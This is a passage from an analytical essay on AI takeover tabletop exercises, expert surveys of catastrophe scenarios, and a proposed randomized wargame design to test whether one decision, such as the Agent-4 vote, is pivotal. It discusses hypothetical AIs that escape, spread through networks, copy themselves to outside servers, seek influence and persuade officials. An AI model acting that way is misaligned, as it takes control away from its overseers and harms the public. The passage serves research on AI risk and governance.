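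In every run, the response depended on whom the players blamed. If they believed China had attacked, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If they believed an AI had escaped, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. A committee that wrongly blamed China in the first week might therefore antagonise the country whose help it needed most.

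So one judgement about who was responsible for the attack could have very large effects in this scenario. Better evidence might settle that question, unlike the vote on Agent-4, where members who agree about the evidence can still disagree about which risk to take. The players wanted the government to invest in identifying attackers quickly. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who the attacker was, such as isolating datacentres that might have been compromised.

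Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. In one run, they pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they needed to coordinate. This fits the argument that the last good chance to act comes before the visible crisis, but it is weak evidence because RAND had written the agents' spread into the scenario. Nothing the players did in the first turn could prevent the events of the second, so the exercise can't show whether their first decision mattered.

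RAND's European branch used the same two-turn format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed, for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable competitor appeared that had few safeguards and that anyone could download. The government then lost the influence it had through FlowGPT's developer.

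This crisis involves misuse, so it provides little direct evidence about AI takeover. But the same difficulties came up in all three countries. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting a failure and harming a company the state had paid for. They also had to rely on that company's account of how dangerous its model was. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of dependence on a much larger scale. Here it slowed officials down even though no AI system was working against them.

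Jedlička expects countries to respond to AI in different ways. The similarity between the three sessions is slight evidence against this, but all three countries are wealthy members of the European Union, and officials who raise the same issues may still make different decisions.

### What the designers decide

Games are good at revealing consequences that nobody had considered. In the game with a worried Chinese government, missiles destroyed datacentres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's chip factories even more important, because one month of their output was now a larger share of the computing power that remained. In the Robot Insurgency exercise, every group wanted to shut down only the riskiest systems, but realised it didn't know whether the government could do that.

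Games can also show where coordination is likely to fail, because the players have different goals and don't know each other's plans. A player who is offered a treaty, for example, may refuse it.

Games can't provide probabilities. If 30 out of 40 games ended in AI takeover, the real risk wouldn't necessarily be 75%, because the designers chose where the story started, how fast AI improved and what each player could do. A facilitator also has to decide on the spot whether an unusual plan works. One player in an AI Futures game wished the outcome of creative strategies depended less on these quick rulings.

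The format may also exaggerate the importance of single decisions. A game that covers nine months cannot show a parliament taking two years to pass a law, or a profession slowly losing its skills. Players also expect to do something each round, so a game cannot easily represent a decade in which millions of people rely on AI a little more each year and nobody makes a notable decision. A designer could make each round last five years, but players would then have to summarise thousands of small choices in one move, which might make the process look more deliberate than it was.

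It isn't clear whether human players make AI seem too weak or too strong. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. But the AIs in the China game gained much of their influence through persuasion, and the participant who described it wasn't sure that real systems would be so persuasive.

### Which catastrophe researchers expect

Many surveys ask experts how likely an AI catastrophe is without asking what kind it would be. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about kinds. In August 2020 they contacted 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future, and estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

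- **Superintelligence:** One hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking AI:** Developers accidentally train many systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- **Easy-to-measure goals:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
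- **War:** AI contributes to a war between humans that causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse:** Someone deliberately uses AI to cause it.

Respondents gave each of the five scenarios a median probability between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" scenarios a median of 20%, so the group had no clear favourite. The first scenario is a sudden takeover and the third is closest to gradual disempowerment, and there is little reason in the medians to think one much more likely than the other.

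Individual researchers disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one gave a probability of 70% or more, and the middle half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario ranged from 5% to 20%. But the researchers hadn't split into camps that were each certain of a different scenario. Six such camps of equal size would have put answers about 28 percentage points from the mean on average, and the actual average was between 9 and 18 points. Respondents also had little confidence in their estimates, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

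Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they now thought the superintelligence scenario less likely than in their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may simply have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

These answers are now more than six years old, and the definitions make them hard to apply here. The third scenario excluded any case in which one of the first two also occurred. If people lost influence gradually for twenty years and AI systems then seized power, a respondent would have had to count this as a takeover. The survey therefore probably understates how often researchers expected gradual losses to play a part. It also didn't separate single decisions from gradual causes, so a war that followed from one leader's order would have gone in the same category as one that followed from decades of tension.

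Newer surveys are larger but don't solve this problem. Sarma and colleagues review the state of forecasting in early 2026. The main survey they cite, by Katja Grace and colleagues, concentrates on dates, and its median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047. Its questions about risk combined extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" into one outcome. Neither this survey nor the 2021 survey clearly separates sudden takeover from gradual loss of influence.

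Question wording would affect the results of any better survey of takeover scenarios. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines that outperform people at every task. Full automation also requires people to adopt the technology, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Asking about the same milestone in different ways can also change the answer by 10 to 15 years. A survey of takeover scenarios would need to try several wordings before anyone could rely on its percentages.

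A survey should ask separately about the speed of an AI takeover and the importance of single decisions. Researchers could ask respondents to imagine that a takeover has happened, then estimate how long people took to lose control and how much the most important single decision would have lowered the risk if it had gone the other way. Someone could reasonably answer "thirty years" and "40 percentage points", much as they might about a town that voted for lead pipes and was slowly poisoned.

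### Replaying one decision

Smith and colleagues want to rerun the Robot Insurgency scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. This would be close to a controlled comparison, but to measure the effect of a decision, researchers would also need an ending that depends on what players do.

The vote on Agent-4 would be a good test. Every game would begin with the same evidence and a competitor two months behind. The facilitator would decide at random whether the committee had voted to continue or slow down, and the players would take over from there. The players shouldn't cast the vote, because a group that chose to slow down would probably also be more cautious in its later decisions, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of the vote from the effect of the group's caution.

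Each game that followed a vote to continue would be paired with one that followed a vote to slow down. Both would use the same dice roll for the AI's values, so that neither group of games did better only because of luckier rolls. Each game would need new players, since people who had seen one ending would play differently. Judges who didn't know the result of the vote would decide whether people still had control at the end. The difference between the two groups in how often people kept control would be the vote's pivotality within the game.

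The three views of AI takeover predict different results in simulation games. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how often games might end in AI takeover if each view were right.

| View | After a vote to continue | After a vote to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| One decision settles the outcome | 85% | 15% |
| People lose control gradually | 80% | 75% |
| There are many branches and reversals | 55% | 45% |

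A third group of games could keep the vote to continue but remove a pressure that operates in every round, for example by putting the competitor two years behind. If this lowered the risk much more than changing the vote did, it would favour the gradual view. Judges could also rate how much control people had after each round. Frequent recoveries of control would support Jedlička, even if the final results looked much the same.

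This would take many games. If takeover happened in 70% of games after one vote and 30% after the other, researchers would need just over 40 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* ran about that many in four years. If the true figures were 60% and 40%, researchers would need nearly 190 games and, at a dozen players per game, would have to fill more than 2,200 places. RAND's two-hour format would make it easier to run that many games, though two hours may be too short for players to reach an ending.

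Language models can already play open-ended war games and could complete thousands of runs cheaply. But the results would only show how language models behave when they play presidents and executives. Researchers would have to run some of the same games with people to check whether the vote had a similar effect.

They should also repeat the experiment under different rules. In one version, Agent-4 could have copied itself to outside servers before the vote, as in the scenario with competing AIs, and in another it could still be confined to OpenBrain. If the vote changed the risk by 40 points when Agent-4 was confined and by 5 points when it had escaped, the vote's importance would depend mainly on whether OpenBrain had contained Agent-4 before the committee met.
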